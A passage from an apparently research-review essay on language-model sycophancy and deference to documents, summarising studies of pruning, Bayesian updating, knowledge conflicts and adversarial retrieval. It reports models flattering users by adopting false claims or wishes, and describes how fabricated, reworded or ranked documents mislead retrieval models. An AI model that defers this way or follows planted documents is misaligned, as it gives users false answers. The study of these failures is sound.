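In a last comparison, the models had first answered half of the questions wrongly. For those questions, the user or a credible source now endorsed the right answer. Across the comparison, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the credible source's answer 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time, respectively.

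Opus 5 looks much better if one counts only its deference to the user, but it followed the credible source on just 27% of claims, half of them true and half false. It therefore accepted at most 54% of the source's corrections, and only if it never followed the source into an error. Sonnet 5 must have followed the source into error at least about 96% of the time, even if it accepted every correction. Its resistance and correction rates for credible sources therefore total between about 96% and 104%, close to the 100% of a model that follows true and false claims equally often. Opus 5 is nearer to the stubborn model in the earlier table of invented models, and Sonnet 5 to the compliant one. Prompts that warned models against agreeing with users also made them less likely to adopt claims from credible sources, which any remedy has to take into account.

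### Removing a thousand weights

Deference to users and deference to documents can rise and fall together without sharing a mechanism. For example, a model that is very sure of its answers will resist both. To test for a shared mechanism, Shapira and colleagues changed the weights of two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to see whether damaging one behaviour would damage the other.

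They first collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to a user without good reason. In half of these the user endorsed a wrong option, and in the other half the user only doubted the right one. None of the examples mentioned an expert, a reference work or a tool. A second set represented behaviour they wanted to keep. Half of it was ordinary instruction-following, and the rest was factual questions with no claim attached.

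The next step was to estimate what each weight contributed to each response. If ℓ is the negative log-probability of a response, then setting a weight w to zero changes ℓ by approximately

Δ = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A positive Δ means that removing the weight should make the response less likely. A weight's pruning score is its average Δ over the sycophantic examples, and its preservation score is the average absolute value of Δ over the other examples. Shapira and colleagues protected the 0.005% of weights in each matrix with the highest preservation scores. From the remaining weights across the whole model, they set the 1,000 with the highest pruning scores to zero, about one in ten million of the eligible weights.

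Zeroing the chosen weights reduced how often Llama gave in to users, from 57.4% to 37.5% of held-out questions with the original wordings. Qwen's rate fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. The reduction extended to new questions and to forms of pressure that had not been used to choose the weights. As a control, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 other weights of similar size, drawn at random from the same matrices. Llama's rate stayed at 57.4% and Qwen's fell only to 50.8%. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although Qwen lost 3.6 points on MMLU.

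They then tested the pruned models on claims from credible sources. The table gives the average shift in log-odds towards the answer the user or source asserted.

| Claim | Llama, before and after pruning | Qwen, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Credible source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Credible source asserts the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

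Pruning weakened all three kinds of movement in both models. In Llama, the useful kind fell most, by 53%, compared with 35% for deference to the user's errors. In Qwen, the useful kind fell least, by 25%. Both models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to use context.

Finally, Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection of weights with examples of deference to credible sources and none of deference to users. Of the weights chosen this way, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen had also been chosen the first time. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 84.7% and 69.9%, which are reasonable estimates of the highest overlap to expect. A selection based on plain factual recall overlapped with the original by 1% or less.

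This causal evidence is stronger than a correlation between two rates, and it shows that some weights in these two models matter for both behaviours. It doesn't show that the behaviours are identical, since the selected weights overlap much less than they do when the same selection is repeated, and the pruned models still often gave in. It also provides little direct evidence about Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, whose weights are not public and which are far more capable than models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

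Copying might also explain part of the result. Most of the claims named an option in a multiple-choice question, and some of the shared weights might just help a model copy that option into its answer. Claims that cast doubt on an answer without naming another help to check this. Pruning reduced Llama's movement by only 11% to 17% after such claims, compared with 35% to 53% after claims that named an answer. Qwen's movement fell by roughly a third or more even after claims that only cast doubt. Copying could therefore account for a good part of the effect in Llama, but probably not in Qwen.

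Shared weights cast doubt on remedies that treat sycophancy as a separate part of a model. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), for example, assumes that each response is either honest or sycophantic, and that the probability of a sycophantic response doesn't depend on what the model believes. This could still describe a model's answers reasonably well, but when the weights are shared, there is less reason to expect that training can remove the sycophancy without changing other behavior.

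### What approval still explains

The best evidence of approval-seeking in Shapira and colleagues' behavioural experiments is that models follow the user's claims more often than those of the user's friend. Neither has any stated expertise, so their claims should count about equally as evidence. Preference training is a natural explanation, but another is that a user who passes on a friend's opinion without endorsing it may seem to doubt it.

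Their tests on the two smaller models also suggest that the models do more than weigh evidence. Some prompts expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said…" followed by a wrong option. A wish is not evidence about a fact, so a model that only weighed evidence would ignore it. Before pruning, Llama gave in to wishes on 57.7% of questions, almost exactly as often as it gave in to users' beliefs and doubts. Qwen gave in to wishes on 73.6% of questions, but to beliefs and doubts on only 51.3%. Pruning reduced how often both models gave in to wishes, so the weights it removed can't serve only to weigh evidence.

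Pruning also had no consistent effect on other behaviours called sycophancy, such as excessive praise for a user's poem or validation of a user's moral views. Approval may well explain those better.

However, models also follow claims when there is no insistent user to please. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models passages containing the right answer, along with a wrong answer that the same model had produced earlier. When the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's own confident statement, the accuracy of Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model, fell by 16.1 points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points, about twice as much.

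The comparison can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the wording, because the insisting prompt changed both. It also shows that a model can stop giving the correct answer without agreeing with the user. Another model, gpt-oss, lost 12.6 points when the user insisted. Among the questions it had answered correctly without the claim, it declined to answer 34 times and adopted the user's answer 19 times. The other two models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma, lost less than 4 points.

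The two accounts are largely compatible. Human approval during training may have taught models to give users' claims too much weight, and in-context updating may be how that weight changes an answer. Shapira and colleagues present their view as a refinement of the older one. If they are right, factual sycophancy is a form of undue deference, made somewhat stronger by the user's position in the conversation, and deference to documents is not a form of sycophancy. This fits the evidence better than the reverse, although the evidence about mechanisms comes from two small models.

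### When a model should change its answer

If sycophancy is updating too much, we need a standard for the right amount. Shapira and colleagues judge a change by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer is correct. By this test, a model does nothing wrong when it follows a well-sourced encyclopedia into a rare error, but it updates too much if it gives up its own firm answer for a stranger's unsupported guess, even if the guess is right.

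In simple cases, Bayes' rule gives the size of the warranted change. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model is 90% sure of A. A source that is right 80% of the time says B. There are two ways this could have happened:

- A is correct and the source is wrong: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18
- B is correct and the source is right: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

The model's confidence in A should fall to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, so it should keep its answer. If the source is right 95% of the time, the two products are 0.045 and 0.095, and confidence in A should fall to 32%, so the model should switch to B.

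With c for the model's confidence and r for the source's reliability, the general formula is

P(A | source says B) = c(1 − r) ÷ [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

With two possible answers, the model should switch exactly when the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. By the same rule, the push, or the distance a claim moves the margin between the two answers, should be log(r ÷ (1 − r)) for a source with reliability r. That is 1.39 at 80% reliability and 2.94 at 95%. A model that is 90% confident has a margin of 2.20, so only the second push is large enough to change its answer. Disagreement from a user who is right 60% of the time should lower the model's confidence from 90% to 86%, and disagreement from one who is right half the time shouldn't change it.

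Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. Compared with Bayes' rule, the models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them relative to advice that agreed. They also changed their answers less often when they could see their first answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The results show that the same model can hold too firmly to its first answer and still give too much weight to contradicting advice. The other models included GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are now old, so the sizes of these errors may not hold for current systems.

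*BASIL* (2025), by Atwell and colleagues, uses a Bayesian standard to separate sycophantic belief changes from reasonable ones. They found that the harm depends on a model's other tendencies, and that sycophancy usually worsens the errors of models that already update too much.

Outside such experiments, the calculation is rarely this easy. It assumes that the model's 90% is accurate and that the source doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the model. With more than two possible answers, the result also depends on how the source's mistakes are spread among them. Suppose there are ten options and the model gives its remaining 10% to the one the source names. If an 80% reliable source spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong options, the model's confidence in its own answer should fall to 20%. If the source always makes the same tempting mistake, the right figure is 69% again. Shapira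 and colleagues used tempting wrong options on a test with many choices, so we can't tell from their adoption rates alone how many of the changes were excessive. They avoid setting a general rule and rely on clear cases, such as a plainly false claim with no support.

Under this test, a flip rate can overstate the problem, because it counts every answer the model abandons as a failure, even when the model had good reason to trust the source. Sonnet 5's near-total acceptance of claims from textbooks and experts may be partly reasonable, but its 78% acceptance of unsupported claims from users is much harder to defend.

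### A user who disputes a correct document

In the cases so far, the model has mostly made the same kind of mistake whether it deferred to the user or to the document. The concept of sycophancy is harder to apply when the document is right and the user rejects it, because the model then has to defer to one of them.

In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) studied this case with 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, in which experts rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. They asked 19 models, with between 0.27 and 32 billion parameters, to give the experts' rating. The simplest prompt contained only the claim, and others successively added a summary of the evidence, the research gaps, and the experts' explanation of their confidence. In some prompts, the user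 disputed the correct rating and argued for one at the opposite end of the scale.

With the claim alone, Mistral-7B answered 52.9% of the questions correctly. When the user added that several researchers disagreed with the correct rating, accuracy fell to 4.3%. Supplying more of the report helped some models but not others:

| Accuracy when the user cites other researchers | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps | With experts' explanation |
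|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

In the last column, the prompt described the experts' confidence, usually in the same words as the answer options, and two of the three models still got about half of the questions wrong. Most of these changes fail the test of warranted updating, because the user's anonymous researchers offer much weaker support than an expert panel that has set out its evidence and reasons.

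The third column is less clear. A description of research gaps is some evidence for lower confidence, and the user was arguing for "low" on about three quarters of the claims. A model that combined the two was giving weight to real evidence, though that evidence was seldom strong enough to justify moving to the bottom of the scale. Koneru and colleagues suggest that isolated signs of uncertainty leave more room for the user's interpretation.

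The user's messages also ended with a request to rate the claim "accordingly". A model might have treated this as an instruction, and following it is neither sycophancy nor a change of belief. This may be one reason why models sided with users over documents here but with credible sources over users in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. Other possible reasons are that the models here were smaller and that a long scientific summary is harder to weigh than a professor's one-line answer. Training probably also affects whether a model sides with the user or the document. Li and colleagues examined this in 27 models by having users and documents disagree.

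In the study, the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% on the bare claims with or without the user's appeal to other researchers. The experts had rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a model could reach almost the same score by giving that answer every time. Gemma's score probably stayed the same because the model was insensitive to the prompt, which makes the result weak evidence that it resists sycophancy.

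### A search that agrees with the user

In the other hard case, the user's question contains a false premise. *FVA-RAG* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks about the health benefits of eating glass. A search engine that ranks pages by their similarity to the question will favour pages that mention eating, glass and health benefits, including satire and discredited myths. The model then reads documents that seem to confirm the premise, and it may defer to both the user and the documents.

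False premises in questions can mislead commercial chatbots. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with live web search on questions about that day's news. Models that answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly were right only 19% to 70% of the time when the question contained a subtly false premise. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Detecting the false premise didn't guarantee a correct answer. The model that detected the most false premises (80%) came second in accuracy, behind one that detected 59% but was better at finding the right source.

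To trace where such errors arise, Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had models search small collections of documents about fictional people and events, with equal support for a right and a wrong answer. In some trials the user added that they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked the model to check. In these trials, accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

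Most of that loss occurred during the search. With the user's suggestion in the prompt, Luna's searches were 55.5 points less likely to return any document that supported the right answer, and Sol's were 41.0 points less likely. When Sol opened such a document, it never adopted the user's answer (0 of 66 trials), and Luna adopted it in 12% of 41 trials. Both models seem to have corrected the user when they had the evidence, but they often lacked it. Other models failed after the search. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the user's answer in 45% of the trials in which it opened documents that supported the right answer.

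Xiao and Yu found no detectable effect on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Yet Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' claims in Shapira and colleagues' test, where it had nothing to check them against. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the contrast suggests that Sonnet 5 defers little to users when it has better evidence.

It's difficult to say whether Luna and Sol were sycophantic. Their searches may have favoured the user's answer, or they may only have repeated the name the user mentioned, which was enough to bring up pages containing it. Xiao and Yu say the overall effect could be confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. A model's final answer might even have been reasonable given only the documents it had read.

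The test of warranted updating is more accurate if it also accounts for how the documents were found. A document supports a claim only to the extent that the search was more likely to return it if the claim were true than if it were false. A search for the health benefits of eating glass will return a page about them whether or not they exist, so the page should hardly raise the model's confidence that they do.

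## What makes a model keep or drop its own answer

Under Bayes' rule, a model choosing between two possible answers should give up its own when the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in that answer. Language models don't carry out this calculation, but they keep an answer more often when they are more confident in it and drop it more often when the document is convincing. Some features that make a document convincing to a model, such as three rewordings of the same claim, add no evidence for the claim.

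### Altered documents in six domains

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, extended earlier studies of conflicts between a model's own answer and a document's by measuring how the model's confidence and the size of the document's error each affect which one the model gives. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the document by graded amounts, multiplying doses, records and news figures by factors of 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. The name Bob Green, for example, became Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, and finally Blob Lawnface.

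Six models answered the questions with and without the documents. The first three columns of figures in the table cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the false value | Gave a third answer | Adopted the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
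| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

The first column is the resistance rate and the last is the correction rate. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true documents equally often, but Opus kept its own correct answer nearly twice as often, so a model can resist more without accepting fewer corrections. The rates for false documents are averages over errors ranging from subtle to absurd, so a test with only subtle errors would presumably have produced more adoption of false answers.

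In every domain, the models adopted the document's value less often the further it was from the truth. The truth margin, which compares the probability of the true answer with that of a particular false one, may explain this. Suppose a model without a document gives the correct dose a probability of 60%, a nearby dose 20%, and a dose ten times too large 0.1%. The margin is log(0.60 ÷ 0.20) = 1.10 over the nearby dose and log(0.60 ÷ 0.001) = 6.40 over the tenfold dose. If a document stating either false dose lowers the corresponding margin by 3, the model will switch to the nearby dose but not to the tenfold one, even though it gives both documents equal weight. The model may also give a document less weight when it contains an absurd figure, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

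Wu and colleagues also compared how often a model adopted the retrieved answer with the probability it had assigned to its own answer beforehand, for the three models whose probabilities were available. Adoption fell as that probability rose, by an amount that varied by domain. Each extra 10 percentage points of probability went with a 4.5-point drop in adoption on the steepest trend line and a drop of about 1 point on the shallowest. Wu and colleagues were still able to improve accuracy by using these probabilities to choose between the model's own answer and the retrieved one.

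### Facts a model barely knows

A model can recognize an altered value as implausible only if it has some idea of the right one. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed this with questions from ClashEval in *When to Trust Context*, which presents a method that has copies of a model debate whether a passage is reliable. They first asked each question 32 times without a document. They called a fact highly known if the model was right at least 85% of the time, weakly known if it was right less than 30% of the time, and unknown if it was never right.

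On highly known facts, the model quickly stopped agreeing with the passage as the alterations grew. On weakly known and unknown facts, it still agreed more than 70% of the time under the most extreme alterations. Much of this deference is reasonable, because a model that can't recall an answer has little basis for rejecting the passage. But the model should still have recognized some of the altered values as wrong. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the passage dates a past census to 2106.

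Models also differ in how often they answer correctly when given altered text. GPT-4o answered 23% of the questions correctly with the mildest alterations and 62% with the most extreme. Llama 3.3 70B answered 5% and 15% correctly. These rates include questions that the models could not have answered without the text.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured how firmly a model holds an answer without using its probabilities. They put each question to the model in seven different wordings and grouped the answers that agreed. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the memory strength of the question is

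S = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The memory strength score is 0 when all seven answers agree, −0.41 when six agree and one differs, and −1.95 when all seven are different. The "high" memory strength group runs from −0.25 to 0, so it contains only questions on which all seven answers agreed. The score measures consistency, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer also scores 0.

They then showed each model one sentence that contradicted its answer and let it choose its original answer, the sentence's answer or "uncertain". All six models kept their original answer more often when their memory strength was higher. GPT-4 kept its answer on 13% of questions from PopQA, a collection by Mallen and colleagues that includes many obscure subjects, and on 50% of those from Natural Questions, which covers better-known subjects.

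Memory strength helps predict which answers a model will keep when contradicted, but it was much less useful for comparing one model with another. Claude 3.5 had strong memories but kept only 2% of its answers on Natural Questions, and chose "uncertain" 42% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B had the weakest memories of the six models and kept 26%. A model's general tendency to defer also depends on something else, probably its training.

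### Repetition and rewording

In a second experiment, Li, Zhou and colleagues kept the false claim the same and varied how they presented it. The table shows how often four of the models adopted the claim on Natural Questions.

| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Claude 3.5 | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 48.0% | 75.2% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| The same sentence three times | 80.9% | 72.8% | 88.2% | 76.1% |
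| Three wordings of the claim | 87.3% | 86.8% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| Three sentences with added detail | 58.6% | 84.2% | 71.3% | 80.9% |

The last row covers slightly fewer questions, but on those questions the rates for one sentence were within four points of those in the first row. Three wordings were the most effective in every model. Exact repetition had no effect on ChatGPT but a large effect on the other three models. Added detail raised GPT-4's adoption by much less than exact repetition did.

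Under Bayes' rule, a model should not move further toward a claim when the same source repeats it. A source that is right 80% of the time warrants a push of 1.39 in log-odds, and two independent sources of that quality warrant 2.77. A model that is 90% sure of its own answer has a margin of 2.20, so it should give way to two independent sources but not to one source that makes the claim twice, because the repetition rests on the same evidence.

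Repeating a claim three times may have an effect partly because the model makes fewer mistakes when answering from the text. In one example, the prompt stated that Michigan State had won the most Big Ten football championships. A model chose the option for Ohio State, then explained that the answer was Michigan State according to the information, and concluded that its choice was correct. It had read the sentence but picked the wrong letter.

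The format of the test can matter as much as the evidence. In the results above, the model's original answer always came first among the options. When Li, Zhou and colleagues put the document's answer first, Llama-2-7B kept 59.4% of its original answers on PopQA, up from 0.4%. That model apparently tended to choose whichever answer came second. GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions hardly changed, and three wordings remained more persuasive than one sentence in either order. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

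*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, published by Athary Naphade in January 2026, compares rewording with independent evidence. Naphade built GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?", with 15,058 documents. To find evidence for both sides, Naphade turned each question into two opposite statements and searched Google for both. Because the questions are disputed, a changed answer is a sign of persuasion but not necessarily an error.

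On a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave four models documents that all opposed each model's original answer. The documents were different from one another in one condition and rewordings of a single document in the other.

| Model | Changed its answer: different documents | Changed its answer: one document reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
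| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Rewordings changed more answers than different documents did in every model. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer after hearing it several times. However, when different documents changed an answer, they did so sooner, after 1.3 to 1.5 documents on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 rewordings. With Llama, different documents were more effective at first, and rewordings overtook them only after the second document.

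The comparison may also be uneven, because the model could see up to ten documents but the average question has fewer than five on each side. On many questions, there may have been more rewordings than different documents. It's safer to conclude that models give rewordings far too much weight than that they prefer them to independent evidence. That excess weight is enough to help an attacker, since rewording a page is much easier than finding independent support for a false claim.

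### Edited and invented documents

Most of these tests use a false claim of one or a few sentences. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used whole documents about medical treatments. They took 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other conditions, with web pages that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful. They then added several kinds of deliberately misleading documents generated by a language model. These included fact-inversion documents, which are helpful pages with their claims reversed, and "liar" documents, which are written from scratch to support the wrong answer.

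The table shows how often two models gave the right answer when the question was neutrally worded and the prompt contained one document.

| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, other health | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-5, other health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 81.6% |
| Helpful page | 95.3% | 98.2% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Harmful page | 70.3% | 37.7% | 80.2% | 43.4% |
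| Fact inversion | 78.8% | 34.5% | 82.9% | 37.1% |
| Liar | 19.2% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 2.6% |

Documents written from scratch lowered accuracy far more than edited ones. On COVID-19, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time after reading a page edited to reverse its conclusion, hardly worse than with no document, but only 31% of the time after reading one written from scratch. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that a document written from scratch is more fluent and covers the topic more fully because it doesn't have to follow the wording of an existing page. An edited page may also keep details that fit the original conclusion. Amirshahi and colleagues did not measure fluency or coherence, and the documents written from scratch might have stated the wrong answer more directly.

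The two groups of questions show that a model can answer correctly without holding the answer firmly. Without documents, both models did about equally well on COVID-19 and on other health topics. With a harmful page, they answered correctly much more often on COVID-19 than on the other topics. Amirshahi and colleagues think developers may have trained models harder against misinformation about the pandemic. The models may also have learned these facts more firmly because so many pages discussed them. Both explanations are tentative because there were so few questions.

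### True and false passages together

A search usually returns several documents, and a false one does less harm if others contradict it. Amirshahi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with one helpful and one misleading document, in both orders, and with sets of ten excerpts, eight of which supported the same side. They conclude that models can stay accurate despite misleading documents when helpful evidence is also present. Yigit-Sert's experiment with mixed passages gave a similar result.

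The GroupQA results fit this too. When Naphade supplied documents from both sides, the four models changed 10% to 22% of their answers, compared with 63% to 68% when different documents all opposed those answers. In another test, the prompt started with one document from each side, followed by more documents. The models then needed more evidence to change their answers. Rewordings also lost some of their influence, but only Llama-3.1-70B showed this consistently.

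More documents can also make a model worse at using a good one. Wu and colleagues added four documents, chosen for their similarity to the question, to the one that contained the true or altered value. GPT-4o's adoption of false values then fell from 58% to 38%, while its acceptance of true values fell only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus benefited much less, with its adoption of false values falling from 29% to 24% and its acceptance of true ones from 90% to 78%. The extra documents seem to have made Opus less responsive to the document containing the value, whether that value was true or false.

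In GroupQA, the order of documents had a small effect compared with adding or removing a document. When one document supported Llama's original answer and one opposed it, the model was 3.5 points more likely to keep its answer if the supporting document came first. An attacker who can influence the search ranking can exploit this effect without extra effort.

The models in Naphade's tests detected contradictions between documents about 90% of the time, but they were much worse at judging which documents had influenced them. When asked which document's removal would change its answer most, Llama-3.1-70B named the right one on only 26% of 200 questions. Naphade identified the right one by removing each document in turn and measuring how much the model's answer changed.

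### Why two older studies disagree

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about how models handle a document that contradicts their own answers. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another of the same type. In the paper's example, the passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered Germany. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write fluent passages supporting a wrong answer. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, models kept 47% of their answers in the first study and followed 96% of the documents in the second.

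Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence. When an experimenter swaps one name in a passage, the rest still fits the original answer, and a model may detect the mismatch. A passage written to support the false answer has no such mismatch. The contrast between edited and invented health documents fits this explanation.

Coherence is unlikely to be the whole reason. Longpre and colleagues judged 84% of a sample of their edited passages to be fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, which is a modest loss of quality for such a large difference in behaviour. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also found that models rarely fell back on memory when names were swapped. For models trained on several passages at a time, with a search that reliably found the answer, the rate of answering from memory was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

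The models themselves are a more likely cause. Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a language model from before the chatbot era, to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. Some of the test questions came from the training set, so the model had practised giving the answer that the edited passage contradicted. It kept its original answer most often on those questions and on similar ones. The rate also varied widely with the training data, from up to 20% for models trained on Natural Questions to up to 75% for models trained on a collection of news questions, a range that the figure of 47% does not show.

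The studies also differ in their questions. For their PopQA test, Li, Zhou and colleagues reused the original and false answers from Xie and colleagues. GPT-4 adopted the false answer on 85% of those questions after reading one sentence, but on 48% of the more familiar ones in Natural Questions. The 96% may therefore be partly due to the models knowing little about the subjects.

Even the measures are hard to compare. Longpre and colleagues' main one is the memorisation ratio:

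memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

The ratio leaves out answers that are neither the original nor the substituted one, and the models tested gave many of these. A model that gave the original answer 20% of the time, the substituted one 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time would have a ratio of 29%. The two headline figures come from different models, questions, documents and possibly measures, so they don't contradict each other, and they can't show how much of the gap is due to coherence.

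### The three-regime proposal

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata proposed that such disagreements arise because researchers compare three different situations, or regimes, and that a different factor should matter most in each.

| Situation | What should matter most |
|---|---|
| The model sees one document and has not stated its own answer | The quality of the document |
| The model's own answer and a conflicting document are both in play | How certain the model is |
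| The prompt tells the model which source to use | The instruction |

His experiments used 450 PopQA questions and the five models that readily adopted a bare false sentence in the earlier sections. He divided the questions into three groups by how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, as a proxy for how certain a model would be.

The evidence for the first situation is the weakest. Given a single false sentence, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time in every group. Popularity therefore made little difference, but with so few answers left unchanged, no factor had much room to show an effect. He also never varied the quality of the document, as he acknowledges. Other studies count against this part of the proposal. In Wu and colleagues' main test, each model saw one document and had not stated an answer in the prompt, yet its confidence predicted whether it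 would adopt the false value. Li, Zhou and colleagues found the same for memory strength.

For the second situation, Jeripity Venkata let the model answer the question in one turn of a conversation and presented the false sentence in the next. Popularity now made a clear difference in four models:

| Model | Followed the false sentence: least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
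| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |

This is good evidence that models defend well-known facts more often once they have stated them. The earlier statement may not be the cause, though, because the second turn also began with "New source disagrees," which warned the model of a conflict. The single-sentence test gave no such warning. When a single message reminded Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini of their earlier answer without that warning, they still nearly always followed the false sentence. A cleaner test would have used the same warning in every condition.

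Llama also resisted some of the claims because they were implausible. The false answers were drawn at random, so in one sentence the father of the American senator Rand Paul was an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE. When Jeripity Venkata removed the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the bare sentence, the effect of popularity in the conversation test shrank but remained statistically significant.

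Instructions had by far the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely followed it, but DeepSeek still did so 71% of the time and Llama 51%. Wu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 followed documents less when encouraged to use its judgment than when told to adhere to them strictly. An instruction can therefore override the other factors, but a model that follows instructions isn't necessarily better at recognising a false document.

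Certainty mattered under these instructions too. When told to use its own knowledge, Llama followed the false sentence on 56% of the least popular subjects and 27% of the most popular. The three situations therefore probably share the same causes, and the design of the prompt determines which of them can affect the answer. The proposal is more useful as a warning against comparing rates from different kinds of prompt than as a theory of why models defer.

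## How training shapes trust in documents

A chat model's deference to documents could come from pretraining or later training. Pretraining rewards a model for using earlier text. If a short story moves the Polish government to Kraków, its later pages will mention Kraków too, and a model that follows the story will predict them better than one that keeps predicting Warsaw. A false statement helps prediction as much as a true one if the rest of the text repeats it. Pretraining also rewards recalling facts, because most texts mention Warsaw without first explaining that it is the capital.

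### What base models already do

*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang et al., 2025) compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers gave each model a multiple-choice question and a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. For example, one question was which US state was the first. The right answer is Delaware, but the paragraph argued for Virginia because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607. The paragraph appeared in the same message as the question, in a separate message from the user, or in a message from the assistant. Base models have no built-in user and assistant roles, so for these the researchers labelled the speakers in the text.

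The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer on Natural Questions, before and after instruction tuning. It counts only questions the model had answered correctly without the paragraph.

| Model | Same message as the question | Separate user message | Assistant message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.9% → 67.1% | 52.3% → 77.3% | 66.4% → 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 88.2% | 52.7% → 92.4% | 65.9% → 88.2% |
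| Mistral-7B | 42.8% → 54.6% | 54.6% → 84.3% | 62.4% → 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% → 79.2% | 68.6% → 84.6% | 78.7% → 86.0% |

The base models already gave up between 43% and 79% of their correct answers, and 11 of the 12 rates were higher after instruction tuning. All four base models followed the paragraph most often when it came from the assistant, whereas three of the four tuned models followed it most often when it came from the user. Han and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning shifts a model's susceptibility from the assistant to the user, which describes the change in ranking but not the more striking increase in the rates.

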